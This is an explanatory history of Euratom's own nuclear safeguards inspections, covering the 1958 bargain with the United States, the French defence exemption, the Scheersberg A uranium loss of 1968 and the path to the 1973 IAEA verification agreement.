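# Euratom's own nuclear inspections and the 1973 verification agreement with the IAEA

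## Nuclear safeguards and the two inspectorates

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), an organisation of European states that began work in 1958, sends its own officials to inspect its members' civil nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, inspects nuclear plants in most of the rest of the world. Each has an inspectorate, whose officials visit plants and check their records, and for years governments disagreed about how the two should fit together in Western Europe. They settled the matter in a verification agreement that the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons signed on 5 April 1973. The agreement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/193, came into force in 1977, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

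Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance that both inspectorates use to verify that nobody has put nuclear material to a forbidden use. Diversion means removing nuclear material from its declared or permitted use.

### Why civil material needs checking

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily and releases energy. Most power reactors run on fuel with a few per cent, while a bomb typically needs around 90 per cent. Enrichment plants, which raise this share, can in principle serve either purpose. Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, note that the owner of a gas centrifuge plant could quickly convert it to make weapon-usable uranium.

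Plutonium, by contrast, forms from some of the uranium inside a working reactor and stays in the spent fuel. That fuel is so radioactive that it is hard to steal or handle. Extracting the plutonium requires dissolving the fuel and separating the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Reprocessing uses the same chemistry whether an electricity company wants the plutonium for fresh fuel or a weapons programme wants it for bombs.

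A nuclear explosive requires little material compared with the stocks of a large nuclear industry. The IAEA plans its inspections using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some specialists think these figures are too high. Rosenthal and colleagues report that the US Department of Energy has declassified the statement that 4 kilograms of plutonium would hypothetically be enough for one device.

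An inspector who discovers that plutonium is missing can report it, but cannot recover it or stop a government that has decided to take it. The IAEA's inspectors report to the Board of Governors, the committee of member states that runs the agency, and the Board can refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council. The Board can do this if it concludes that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. The agency does not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb or find out where the material went.

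Safeguards are useful because a government that expects early detection may decide against trying to build a weapon, and if it tries anyway, other governments learn of it before the weapon exists. The IAEA therefore aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because little work remains before such material can go into a bomb. For plutonium still inside spent fuel, the traditional goal is three months, which means about four visits to a reactor each year. For natural or low-enriched uranium, it is a year. These are rough estimates, and the one-year goal was set when most enrichment plants were too large and slow to convert quickly to producing highly enriched uranium. The agency acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible and that nobody can really quantify deterrence.

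Governments knew that inspection was a weak form of control when they adopted it. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, describes the American proposals of 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have managed nuclear energy itself. Analysts of that period had considered leaving the plants in national hands and only inspecting them, but rejected the idea as too easy to defeat. Governments adopted it a decade later because it required them to give up less sovereignty and they thought an imperfect control better than none. Ozga argues that they thereby lowered the aim from preventing states from acquiring nuclear weapons to preventing the diversion of material. Officials planning the IAEA knew that a stock of material for peaceful use looks exactly like one for military use.

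### Keeping the books

The central technique is material accountancy, which Rosenthal and colleagues compare to checking a bank account. The account corresponds to a material balance area, a defined space such as a storage vault, a reactor core or a processing hall, where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. Most plants have several such areas. At intervals the operator calculates from the records how much material should be there (the book inventory), then measures how much is there. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF.

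An imaginary plant makes reactor fuel containing plutonium. It starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships out 280. At the end of the year, the staff measure what is left and find 219 kilograms.

Book inventory: 200 + 300 − 280 = 220 kg

Material unaccounted for: 220 − 219 = 1 kg

If a plant's accounts show a kilogram of plutonium missing, somebody may have taken it, but the figure alone cannot settle the question. Every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, and a thin film of plutonium clings to the inside of pipes and tanks. If the errors in the plant add up to about 2 kilograms either way, a difference of 1 kilogram is unremarkable. *Material Unaccounted For* (MUF), a U.S. Department of Energy glossary entry, states that some MUF should be expected where workers process powders and liquids. Where they only store and move whole, countable items, it should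 be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation.

Measurement uncertainty grows with the size of the plant. If the hypothetical plant had ten times the throughput and instruments of the same percentage accuracy, the uncertainty would be 20 kilograms, more than twice the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that at the largest reprocessing plants, the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb could fall within the measurement error. Inspectors there have to rely on other methods.

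Inspectors rely mainly on seals, cameras and random sampling. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit. A camera above a spent-fuel pond records whether anyone has lifted a fuel assembly out. Inspectors also measure items picked at random and draw conclusions about the whole stock from those, so they do not have to measure everything.

Safeguards inspection differs from ordinary industrial bookkeeping because the inspectors cannot assume that the records are honest. Under IAEA safeguards the suspected thief is the state, which may also be supplying the figures. Rosenthal and colleagues work through a simple case in which a store holds forty cans, each containing about 2 kilograms of plutonium. Between two inspections the state empties four cans and takes about a tenth of a kilogram from each of the other thirty-six, removing some 11.6 kilograms in total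 but leaving all forty cans on the shelf.

An inspector who only counts the cans finds nothing wrong. Tipping a few may reveal an empty one, unless the state has filled it with something of the same weight. A portable neutron detector can expose this substitution because the ballast does not emit the neutrons that plutonium does. The inspector does not have to test every can, since a random sample of eighteen has roughly a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the four emptied cans. But a detector used only to check for plutonium will pass the other thirty-six, which still hold nearly all of theirs. To detect the small thefts, the inspector must measure precisely how much plutonium each can contains, or open some and send samples to a laboratory, which is slow and expensive and disrupts the plant.

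One can think of another deception to get around each such countermeasure, and the state has the advantage because its people are in the plant every day and know broadly what the visiting inspectors will do. Rosenthal and colleagues admit that it is easy to imagine a determined state winning. They add that nobody has detected or reported a meaningful diversion of declared material under a safeguards agreement of the kind the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, and that states bent on a weapon have generally built secret plants elsewhere. The lack of detected diversions is some comfort, but it is weak evidence by itself because the record would look the same if a careful cheat had succeeded. The fact that states avoided inspected plants is better evidence, since it suggests that governments with something to hide took the inspectors seriously.

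### Two bodies from the same year

Euratom and the IAEA both date from 1957, and both had to promote nuclear energy as well as control it, but their inspectors' authority had different sources.

The IAEA's Statute came into force on 29 July 1957. It allows the agency to apply safeguards to projects that it supplies or assists, to arrangements between states at the parties' request, and to a state's own activities at that state's request. Safeguards therefore require a state's consent, which it gives in a safeguards agreement. Even the general rules for inspectors, which the agency's Board adopted in 1961, bind a state only where an agreement with that state incorporates them. In 1959 the safeguards division had five professionals and two secretaries, with no inspectors and nothing to inspect. Rosenthal and colleagues date the first inspection to 1962, when two inspectors visited a research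 reactor in Norway.

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957 as part of the movement for European integration, and it took effect on 1 January 1958. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, describes Euratom in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) as a supranational system in which the members handed part of their sovereignty to a common Commission, whose safeguards rules bind the companies and laboratories that run the plants as well as the governments. The IAEA has no comparable authority over operators. A Euratom member cannot refuse an inspection by arguing that it never agreed to one, because it accepted the whole system when it joined.

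The two bodies also define diversion differently. Under the verification agreement and similar agreements, the IAEA looks for material that has left peaceful use for nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". Euratom's Commission must satisfy itself that material is used only as its users declared. Euratom's test is stricter in that it catches any undeclared change of use, however harmless, but looser in that a user who openly declares a military purpose has diverted nothing. The Euratom treaty also exempts material for defence from inspection once its processing for that purpose is under way.

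That exemption mattered because France, one of the six, was building a bomb. It had no intention of letting a European treaty stop it, and it carried out its first nuclear test in February 1960. Mildenstein lists the wish to keep West Germany from developing nuclear weapons among the motives for Euratom's safeguards, which is unsurprising only twelve years after the war. The six had thus created a system that could hold members to their word about how they used nuclear material, but left France free to arm. Mildenstein reasonably concludes that the Euratom Treaty is not a classical non-proliferation instrument.

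### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and has been in force since 5 March 1970. It divides states into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which promises never to make or acquire nuclear explosives and must accept safeguards, under an agreement with the IAEA, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to help other states acquire nuclear explosives, but the treaty does not oblige them to accept inspections at home. France belonged to the first class, though it stayed outside the treaty until 1992, while its five Euratom partners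 belonged to the second.

The treaty created a practical difficulty for those five, because Euratom officials already inspected their plants and now the IAEA was to inspect them too, or at least satisfy itself in some other way that all was in order. In most countries, nuclear accounting has three steps: the operator measures the material, the state collects the figures and reports them, and the IAEA verifies the state's report. Euratom did not fit neatly into any of these roles. Unlike a government's own nuclear office, it was independent of each national government, and each of the six members had its own reasons to want its neighbours watched. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the United States regarded Euratom as an international organisation in its own right, with a strong interest in preventing misuse.

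The Soviet Union saw Euratom as a group of Western allies. It was not a member and could not check Euratom's findings, and Soviet leaders wanted West Germany's plants checked more than any other country's. Giving Euratom better instruments would not have helped much, because people believe a figure for missing plutonium only if they trust those who measured it. Accountancy therefore could not settle the question the two inspectorates had raised, which was whether a group of allies may certify its own good conduct to its rivals.

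## 1955–1958: How Euratom won the right to inspect itself

In 1958 the United States became the first outside government to accept Euratom's own inspections. It agreed to supply the six member states with reactors and fuel, and gave up the inspections it normally required of its customers. Critics called this self-inspection, because only Euratom's own officials would check the group's plants. The American decision followed a bargain among the Europeans that left France free to build nuclear weapons.

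### What the six wanted

Western Europe was short of fuel in the 1950s, and its governments hoped that nuclear power would make up some of the shortage. In June 1955 the foreign ministers of the six met at Messina, in Sicily, and took up plans for an atomic community and a common market. Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, finds that France pressed hardest for the atomic community, while West Germany and the others cared more about the common market. He concludes that a deal on Euratom was probably a precondition for the common market. That gave France a strong bargaining position, since its partners could not easily let Euratom fail.

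Jean Monnet, the French official who had headed the six countries' Coal and Steel Community, wanted Euratom to be exclusively peaceful. It would own all the fissile material in the member states, and its rules would bind them equally. This suited the governments that worried about West Germany. The occupying powers had banned significant nuclear work there, and the agreements that lifted the ban in 1955 relied on Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's promise not to make atomic weapons on German territory. Skogmar doubts that the promise was a solid guarantee, partly because Adenauer had made it conditional on circumstances not changing. If Euratom owned West Germany's plutonium, a later government that decided to build a bomb would find it much harder to do so.

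Monnet meant Euratom to rule out nuclear weapons programmes, including France's. Prime Minister Guy Mollet accepted this in January 1956 and renounced a French bomb, but dropped the renunciation after opposition at home. The French government had allowed secret studies of a weapon at the end of 1954 and set aside secret money for it in May 1955. It also wanted a plant to enrich uranium, which Britain was keen to help build until the United States objected. According to Skogmar, the French national defence committee recognised in March 1955 that the country could not manage a complete civil and military programme alone, so it told the foreign minister to seek a European atomic body that could help.

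France's partners disliked this. The Dutch argued that a military programme outside Euratom would "break down the whole conception of control", a remark that Ozga found in British diplomatic files. But they all remembered that the French parliament had rejected a treaty for a European army in August 1954, partly because influential people in Paris thought it would prevent France from building a bomb. In April 1956 the committee drafting the plans, under the Belgian foreign minister Paul-Henri Spaak, dropped the requirement to renounce nuclear weapons. France agreed to wait four years before building a nuclear device, on condition that every member except West Germany could continue weapons research in the meantime.

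West Germany weakened the plan for its own reasons. It did not want Euratom to own nuclear material and proposed that Euratom have only "custody" of it. In November 1956 it accepted Euratom as the sole buyer, but with exceptions for when supplies ran very short or Euratom abused its position.

The negotiators still needed a rule for the inspectors. A ban on military use would have kept France out, while a written exemption for France alone would have offended partners who insisted on equality. Euratom avoided both problems by having its inspectors check only whether nuclear material was used as declared. This rule was the same for every member, and a French plant that declared its plutonium for weapons would pass. Only Adenauer's promise prevented West Germany from making such a declaration, since the Euratom treaty did not forbid it.

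Euratom also had to make sure that its members kept any promises they had made to foreign suppliers about imported material. If the United States sold uranium for peaceful use only, Euratom's inspectors had to enforce that condition. France could therefore make plutonium for bombs from its own uranium but not from American uranium. It could still burn American fuel in its power stations and save its own uranium for weapons.

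American officials understood the test and described it, with their Euratom counterparts, in an April 1958 memorandum now in the Wilson Center's archive, *Note on Control by the Joint US-Euratom Working Party* (1958). Ozga quotes American papers in which officials optimistically assumed that Euratom would track military material until a factory began making it into weapons. The Western European Union, a defence organisation that monitored West German rearmament, would then take over. In one paper from December 1956, they even presumed that Euratom would have access to French weapons research. France never agreed to that, and within a few years it was keeping Euratom's inspectors out of its military plants altogether.

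### The American offer

The United States had several reasons to help Euratom. It wanted a united Western Europe as a stronger ally against the Soviet Union, and it thought a common authority would restrain French and West German nuclear ambitions. It also wanted to sell reactors. American designs ran on enriched uranium, and European buyers would depend on the United States for it. Ozga notes that a low price for this fuel would discourage the Europeans from building their own enrichment plants.

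In February 1958 President Eisenhower approved a joint programme with Euratom in principle. The State Department and the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) described its terms in a progress report to the National Security Council (NSC), attached to James Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. Utilities in the six Euratom countries would build American-type power stations with a total capacity of about a million kilowatts by 1963. The stations were to cost no more than $350 million, of which the United States would lend up to $135 million. It would also sell Euratom enriched uranium containing 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 over twenty years, much of the early supply on credit, and guarantee a ceiling on the cost of making the fuel elements. Each side would put about $50 million into joint research in the first five years.

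When the United States supplied a power reactor, it normally obtained the right to send its own inspectors, who could examine the operating records and visit any place they needed to see. Euratom refused them. Monnet had already told American diplomats that it was "intolerable" for Europe to be under control while the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and Britain were not. The Europeans asked for terms like Britain's and Canada's, and they did not want foreign inspectors learning their companies' commercial secrets.

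They were even less willing to admit the IAEA. Max Kohnstamm, who led Euratom's negotiators, told American officials that IAEA inspectors would bring neighbours "whom neither of us trust" into the heart of Europe, meaning the Soviet Union and its allies. Ozga reports that the six members had each been telling the United States since 1956, before Euratom existed, that they did not want to admit the IAEA.

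The objection to American inspectors was less deeply rooted. Italy had just brought into force a power agreement with the United States. Such agreements normally carried full safeguards, so at least one of the six had found American inspection tolerable when negotiating for itself. The new Community, however, was asking for the standing of a major power, so it is hard to know whether Euratom would have turned down the fuel and the loans over inspection. The AEC's negotiators were convinced that it would, and nobody in Washington tested this.

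### Cole's campaign

The State Department was ready to give way. *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written for congressional hearings in June 1960, says the department had "advocated from the beginning" that the United States should accept Euratom's controls. The reason it gives is that American inspection rights had "very little validity in fact", because the United States was unable or unwilling to do the policing they required. There was some truth in this. By mid-1958 AEC teams had inspected six American-built reactors abroad, but only during start-up and early operation, and the AEC thought it would be very hard to find and train enough inspectors for a worldwide system. But the same weakness could equally have been an argument for giving the work to the IAEA, as Sterling Cole wanted.

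Cole was the IAEA's first Director General. As a congressman he had chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which would have to consider the Euratom programme, so he knew the people making the decision. On 12 May 1958 he wrote to Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, and three days later to Eisenhower. The letter to Eisenhower, marked "Personal and Confidential", appears in the document list of the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958–1960, Western European Integration and Security*.

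Krige's article *Euratom and the IAEA* (2015) is about Cole's campaign and is based on his letters and on American, British and European archives. Cole argued that the exception undermined his agency's central purpose. The IAEA was supposed to become the controller of all the world's fissionable material, and its most important sponsor was now helping six industrial countries stay outside its control. The AEC expected Western Europe to be one of the first large regions to develop nuclear power, so the IAEA stood to lose some of its earliest and most important work.

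His other argument was that if Western Europe could have its own inspectors, other regions would ask for the same. Cole predicted demands for a "Latinatom", a Latin American counterpart to Euratom. Japan, Argentina and Brazil did eventually seek terms modelled on Euratom's. AEC officials shared part of this worry in 1958, expecting Japan and others to demand whatever Euratom got. Cole also complained that the United States was sorting countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

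In August 1962, after leaving the IAEA, Cole explained his reasoning about precedent more fully to a committee of the U.S. Congress. He said that once the United States had made an exception for one government, it could not refuse others without making enemies, and that suppliers competing for customers would be tempted to offer lighter inspection as part of the sale. He was speaking about agreements between the United States and single countries and did not mention Euratom, but the 1958 offer fits his description rather well. The United States had wanted a European market for its reactors, and it relaxed its inspection terms to get an agreement.

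John Foster Dulles gave the fullest statement of the other side in his *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles*, sent to Strauss on 23 May. Two months of talks had persuaded him that Euratom would break off negotiations if the United States insisted on its own inspectors. He argued that the Community needed "a status of equality" to achieve its political purpose, and could not accept outside inspection at least until the major powers did too. In his view, giving Euratom the responsibility would encourage it to build a good control system, which the United States would help set up and would have the right to make sure worked. He also thought it politically impossible for America's main continental allies to open a crucial part of their economies to IAEA teams that, as the Europeans argued, would include Soviet and East European staff.

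Dulles was also worried about France. The government in Paris had fallen in April, its successor was under attack over Algeria, and there was already talk of bringing back Charles de Gaulle. Dulles took this as evidence that Europe quickly needed a larger political framework, and he wanted the programme before Congress that summer. Krige thinks the American concession shows how committed Dulles and Eisenhower were to a supranational Europe. The letter supports his view, since it gives far more space to European politics than to detecting diversions.

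Dulles's officials had drafted the letter before he saw Cole's. In a covering note, Dulles told Strauss that Cole's letter did not change his views, but that they should discuss it before anyone replied. The State Department and the AEC came closer to answering Cole in their progress report. They admitted that countries with stricter terms might complain, but argued that the six were close allies through NATO and that the United States traditionally supported European unity. This explained why the United States was willing to trust Euratom, but it hardly answered the objection about precedent. A Latin American government could also cite its friendship with the United States, and Cole's complaint was that American trust was deciding who faced inspection.

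The reply to his other argument was stronger. The two agencies judged IAEA inspection "politically infeasible at this time", and the IAEA could not yet have begun it anyway. It did not appoint the director of its safeguards division until the end of July 1958, two months after Dulles wrote. Waiting for the IAEA would have delayed the programme for years. Cole could reasonably have answered that an agency with nothing to inspect would never acquire inspectors, and that a promise to transfer the work later would have given the IAEA something to prepare for.

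The negotiators went ahead, and the two sides signed an agreement in Brussels on 29 May and in Washington on 18 June, according to CVCE's *Agreement between the US Administration and the European Atomic Energy Community* (1958). The quarrel became public between those dates, when the *New York Times* reported on 8 June that the AEC was objecting to the accord. Bernard Baruch, who had presented the American control plan of 1946, read the article and wrote to Eisenhower the next day, asking for assurance that Euratom would not inspect itself. By then, American and Euratom officials were discussing a letter that would interpret the safeguards terms and make clear that some form of outside verification remained.

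The AEC could now cite that letter, and according to the progress report both agencies were satisfied that the arrangement was "entirely adequate". Congress approved the programme in August. The State Department later claimed that the Joint Committee had raised no question about safeguards during its long consideration of the programme. This is odd, because Douglas Dillon, a senior department official, had prepared testimony on safeguards for July.

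### What Euratom promised

The agreement of May and June was a short statement of principle, with a memorandum of understanding that described the joint programme. A fuller agreement for cooperation followed in November. Under these documents Euratom guaranteed that it would use American material, and any plutonium made from it, only for peaceful purposes, and agreed not to export the material without American permission.

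Euratom had to run its controls on principles that the United States accepted, which closely resembled the rules in ordinary American agreements. Euratom's inspectors were to examine the design of each plant, require operators to keep records and submit reports, place material not in use in safeguarded storage, and have full access to the plants. The United States thus kept most of its usual safeguards but let the Community carry them out.

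The United States would help Euratom build the system and then consult Euratom frequently. Each side could visit the other and verify "by mutually approved scientific methods" how well the other's controls were working. The June letters were meant to establish this point. If Euratom failed to operate the system as agreed, the United States could end the whole programme.

These rights were weaker than they looked. Both sides had to approve any method of verification, so Euratom could block those it found intrusive. To use their right to end the programme, American officials would first have had to discover that Euratom's controls were failing, which was difficult without inspectors in the plants, and then to abandon a project that the State Department considered essential to European unity. Ozga adds that the United States gave up its usual rights to restrict transfers of material within the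 Community and to decide whether users could reprocess spent fuel. Giving up control over reprocessing was a considerable concession, because reprocessing yields separated plutonium.

Cole won some concessions for the IAEA. If reactors running on American fuel produced more plutonium than Euratom needed for peaceful purposes, the IAEA would have the first option to buy the surplus. Euratom would consult the agency so that the two control systems were reasonably compatible. Once the IAEA had a working system, Euratom and the United States would consult each other about letting it take over safeguards on the joint programme. Kratzer, in *IAEA Safeguards*, calls the language negotiators added to soften the conflict "hortatory", meaning it encouraged an outcome without requiring one. Ozga reports that Euratom never began the consultations on the transfer.

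The power programme for which the United States had made these concessions soon shrank. Energy had become more plentiful, and when Euratom and the AEC first invited proposals for reactors, they received only one firm offer, for a station in Italy. By 1960 the AEC had decided to close the first phase of the programme with only that station, although two other projects were under discussion for 1965. In its 1960 briefing paper, the State Department still maintained that the United States had the right to verify Euratom's system and to "satisfy itself that it is operating properly".

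American officials had little success when they tried to exercise that right. Euratom steered their reviews towards its headquarters, where they could discuss inspection techniques but could not read the records or inspection reports. It also refused to let them visit plants to check the material on hand against its books, saying such visits would infringe its sovereignty. Ozga recounts that in 1967 the AEC concluded that it could not evaluate how effective Euratom's safeguards were.

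## 1958–1968: How Euratom's inspections worked

American officials who tried to evaluate Euratom's inspections got little further than its headquarters, but the rules for those inspections were public. They are in Chapter 7 of the Euratom treaty. The current text, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), differs from the 1957 wording mainly in court names and cross-references. On paper, the rules gave Euratom's inspectors stronger backing than the IAEA's had. But Euratom found its powers hard to use against France, and they did not prevent the loss of some 200 tonnes of uranium on a voyage between two member states in 1968.

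### Declarations and records

Under Article 78, anyone who sets up or operates an installation that produces, separates or uses nuclear material must declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission, Euratom's executive. Inspectors need this information to work out where material enters and leaves and how much the plant can handle. The Commission must also approve the chemical techniques reprocessing plants use on spent fuel. In her article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, Mildenstein reads this as a power to authorise operators, which the IAEA lacks.

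Article 79 requires operators to keep records that allow the Commission to account for all their material, including material in transport. The treaty left the details to regulations, and by 1960 the Commission had adopted two. Regulation 7 dealt with the technical declarations. Regulation 8 required operators to keep accounts, report their stocks and movements of material, and open their records on demand. Ozga describes a system of monthly inventories that covered everything from the mine to the power station and did not exempt small quantities. The rules were in place about two years before the IAEA's first inspection.

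Euratom also compared the sender's and receiver's reports for each transfer. If a Belgian plant reported sending 50 kilograms of uranium to an Italian one, the Italian plant should have reported receiving 50 kilograms. A thief would have had to falsify both plants' records to hide a loss in transit. But the comparison worked only if the second report arrived. In the early years companies often filed reports late, incomplete or not at all, so a missing receipt was weak evidence of a loss.

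Under Article 80, the Commission can require operators to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium in a store that it supervises, but it must return the material as soon as the holder asks.

### Getting into the plant

Before an inspector's first assignment in a country, the Commission must consult the government, and this consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. At the plant, the inspector shows a document proving his authority. Article 81 then gives him access "at all times" to all places and data, and to everyone whose work involves safeguarded material, as far as his task requires. The government may send officials with him, but they must not delay him. As Mildenstein points out, the treaty does not require advance notice, so the Commission can send inspectors unannounced.

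According to Ozga, the treaty's language on access to places, data and persons is the same as in the IAEA's Statute. If somebody refuses access, the IAEA can report the refusal to its Board, but the Commission can ask the President of the European Court of Justice to order the inspection, and the President must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards. Once an inspection is ordered, the national authorities must make sure that the inspectors get in.

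This arrangement suits cases where a company is cheating and its government wants to stop it. It is weaker if the government itself is hiding something, because the Commission has no police and would depend on that government for access. Under Article 82, the Commission can direct a government to end an infringement by a fixed date, and if the government fails to do so, the Commission or another member state can take it straight to the Court. European law normally gives a government the chance to answer the allegations before a case begins, and Mildenstein takes the omission of this step as a sign that the founders saw safeguards as urgent. Allowing other members to sue also gave France, for example, a legal means of acting on its suspicions about West Germany.

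Operators face four sanctions under Article 83, in order of severity:

- a warning;
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under an administrator or board that the Commission and the national government choose together;
- the withdrawal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material.

An operator can appeal to the Court, and the appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. The last sanction could close a plant, and the IAEA had no comparable power over companies. But the Commission imposed no sanctions in the 1960s, not even a warning. Its first, in 1990, put an operator under outside administration for a time.

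### Who owned the plutonium

Monnet's original plan for Euratom to own its members' fissile material survived in a weaker form. Article 86 makes the Community the formal owner of "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, but Article 87 gives the companies that hold them an unlimited right to use them. Community ownership therefore changed very little day to day for an electricity company with enriched fuel in its reactor. Mildenstein calls the ownership nominal. However, she also cites a 1978 ruling in which the Court of Justice reasoned that any loss or misuse of the material concerns the Community because the material is Community property. The Community did not own natural uranium, but operators still had to account for it.

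The treaty also made a separate Euratom office, the Supply Agency, responsible for arranging purchases of ores and nuclear fuel. The Commission could use these supply powers to attach conditions to a sale, and France resisted. In 1959 France tried to supply Denmark and Sweden with material free of safeguards, as both had requested. Ozga recounts that the Commission prevented French deals with Canada and Sweden by insisting on conditions of use, but that France reached an arrangement with South Africa.

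From 1965 the French government stopped telling the Supply Agency about its dealings in enriched uranium and plutonium, the two materials that matter most for weapons. France had the largest military programme of any member, and it withheld this information for several years. The treaty's supply rules had been due for confirmation or replacement at the start of 1965, and France based its position on the passing of that date. The dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice as Case 7/71, which the legal database InforMEA summarises.

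### Keeping to the declared use

All these powers serve to enforce Article 77, under which nobody may divert material from its "intended uses as declared by the users". In the 1960s, the IAEA's Statute required it to ensure that material in its care did not further any military purpose. The narrower wording about nuclear explosives came later, with the NPT.

Suppose a reprocessing plant sends 10 kilograms of plutonium to a laboratory that has declared it for experiments. Without telling the Commission, the laboratory then passes the plutonium to a company that makes fuel for power stations. Euratom should treat this as a diversion, because the plutonium has left its declared use. An IAEA inspector who finds the plutonium at the fuel company, with the transfer in the books, has no diversion to report, because it is still in peaceful use.

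If the laboratory declares that the same shipment is for a bomb and uses it to make one, it meets Euratom's test as long as no foreign supplier has attached conditions to the plutonium, but it fails the IAEA's test.

Euratom's test catches more when the declaration is more precise. A user who declares "research" rather than a particular experiment can do many things with plutonium without departing from the declared use.

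Article 84 contains the defence exemption that France had wanted. The exemption begins when material is "in the course of being specially processed" for a defence purpose, and it continues once the material is in a military establishment under an operational plan. But the same article forbids the Commission to discriminate according to the material's intended use. The two provisions are compatible only if everyone agrees when special processing starts.

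Ozga describes a dispute between the Commission and France over which installations Euratom could inspect. The Commission asked to inspect every nuclear installation in France except those actually manufacturing weapons. It argued that it had to verify declared uses, civil or military, and that its authority ran from the mine until special preparation for defence began. France replied that the defence exemption covered the whole chain of production if the final product was a weapon. In 1961 France refused to let Euratom apply safeguards to what it called its "defence cycle", which included the plutonium plant at Marcoule and the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte.

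The Commission had the better reading of the text. If the exemption had covered everything intended for defence from the start, the drafters would not have needed to mention special processing. But France controlled the plants, and the Commission's inspectors did not get in. The effect went beyond the weapons themselves. As US Atomic Energy Commission officials had written, without full access there would be no way to know whether other materials were entering the programme "surreptitiously". Euratom could still check the books of the civil plants that shipped to Marcoule, but it could not follow the material once it was inside.

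### The cargo of the *Scheersberg A*

The system's best-known failure involved a private sale of natural uranium and no military plant. On 17 November 1968 the freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp for Genoa with 560 drums of uranium concentrate, or yellowcake. According to TIME's *Uranium*, an article on the loss, the cargo weighed 200 tons and was worth $3.7 million. The ship never reached Genoa, and on 2 December it docked empty at Iskenderun in Turkey. The affair is usually called "Plumbat", after the word stencilled on the drums.

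Journalists reconstructed the sale in the late 1970s. A Brussels company was selling uranium from the former Belgian Congo to a small chemical firm in Wiesbaden, West Germany, that dealt in soaps and decontamination products from a few cramped rooms. The buyer claimed to need the uranium as a catalyst for making petrochemicals. Another company would have to treat the uranium first, and the buyer initially proposed one in Casablanca. The seller warned that sending uranium to Morocco, even temporarily, would require the Commission's export permission, which would be slow and difficult to get. The buyer then found a firm in Milan instead.

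That change made the transaction a transfer within the Community. The ship would still spend days on the open sea, where nobody from Euratom could see it, but the seller did not regard the voyage as an export. The buyer avoided the Commission's control at the Community's outer border by naming an Italian destination.

The supply officials in Brussels approved the sale on 30 October 1968. They asked technical colleagues whether uranium could serve as a catalyst, and learned that it could. According to the journalists, they made no checks on the buyer. No one seems to have looked closely at the firm in Milan either. It sold dyes to the textile industry and had no equipment for handling uranium. Euratom's safeguards division, which was then moving to Luxembourg, was not responsible for monitoring the deal.

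That division of work was probably the most damaging mistake. Article 78 required any plant that used uranium to declare its technical characteristics, so a Milan firm about to process 200 tonnes of it should have had a declaration on file. If the supply officials had asked their safeguards colleagues for the declaration or sent an inspector to the premises, both of which Euratom already had the legal power to do, they might well have stopped the shipment.

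The missing receipt left a gap in the accounts. The Milan firm neither reported that the uranium had arrived nor answered Euratom's letters, and officials blamed the Italian post. They took about seven months to establish that the cargo was gone, which puts the discovery around June 1969. That is within the IAEA's usual one-year goal for detecting the loss of natural uranium. The ship had unloaded within about two weeks of leaving Antwerp, so even a prompt alarm in December would have come too late to recover the uranium, although it would have given investigators a fresher trail.

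When Enrico Jacchia, the head of the safeguards division, finally questioned the buyer, the firm replied that it had acted for a client. Its lawyers refused to name the client and claimed that Euratom's rules obliged it to respect commercial confidence. The defence was doubtful, since Article 81 gives inspectors access to the data of those who deal with safeguarded material. Euratom referred the matter to the West German, Belgian and Italian police, but only the Germans seem to have made a serious effort. They boarded the ship about a year later and found that someone had removed the relevant pages from its log.

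The uranium probably went to Israel, which had a reactor at Dimona that could turn it into plutonium. An Israeli agent under arrest in Norway in 1973 reportedly told the police that the ship had carried uranium to Israel. He later denied having confessed, and Israel has denied responsibility. His reported statement fits what journalists learned about the ship's movements and ownership, but it does not prove that the uranium reached Israel.

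The Commission discussed the loss in secret at the end of 1969 and closed the file. The public learned of it in 1977, when Paul Leventhal, who had worked on nuclear proliferation for the US Senate, described it at a conference in Salzburg. JTA's news report, *Senate Committee May Probe Missing Cargo of Uranium*, quotes him as saying that the shipment was under Euratom safeguards. The report gives the cargo as 20 tons and the flag as West German, while TIME gives 200 tons and a Liberian flag. The larger figure is correct and appears in the title of Brunner's reply to the European Parliament on 10 May, *Statement by Dr. Guido Brunner, Member of the Commission* (Brunner, 1977), after the Socialist Group asked about the disappearance of 200 tonnes of natural uranium.

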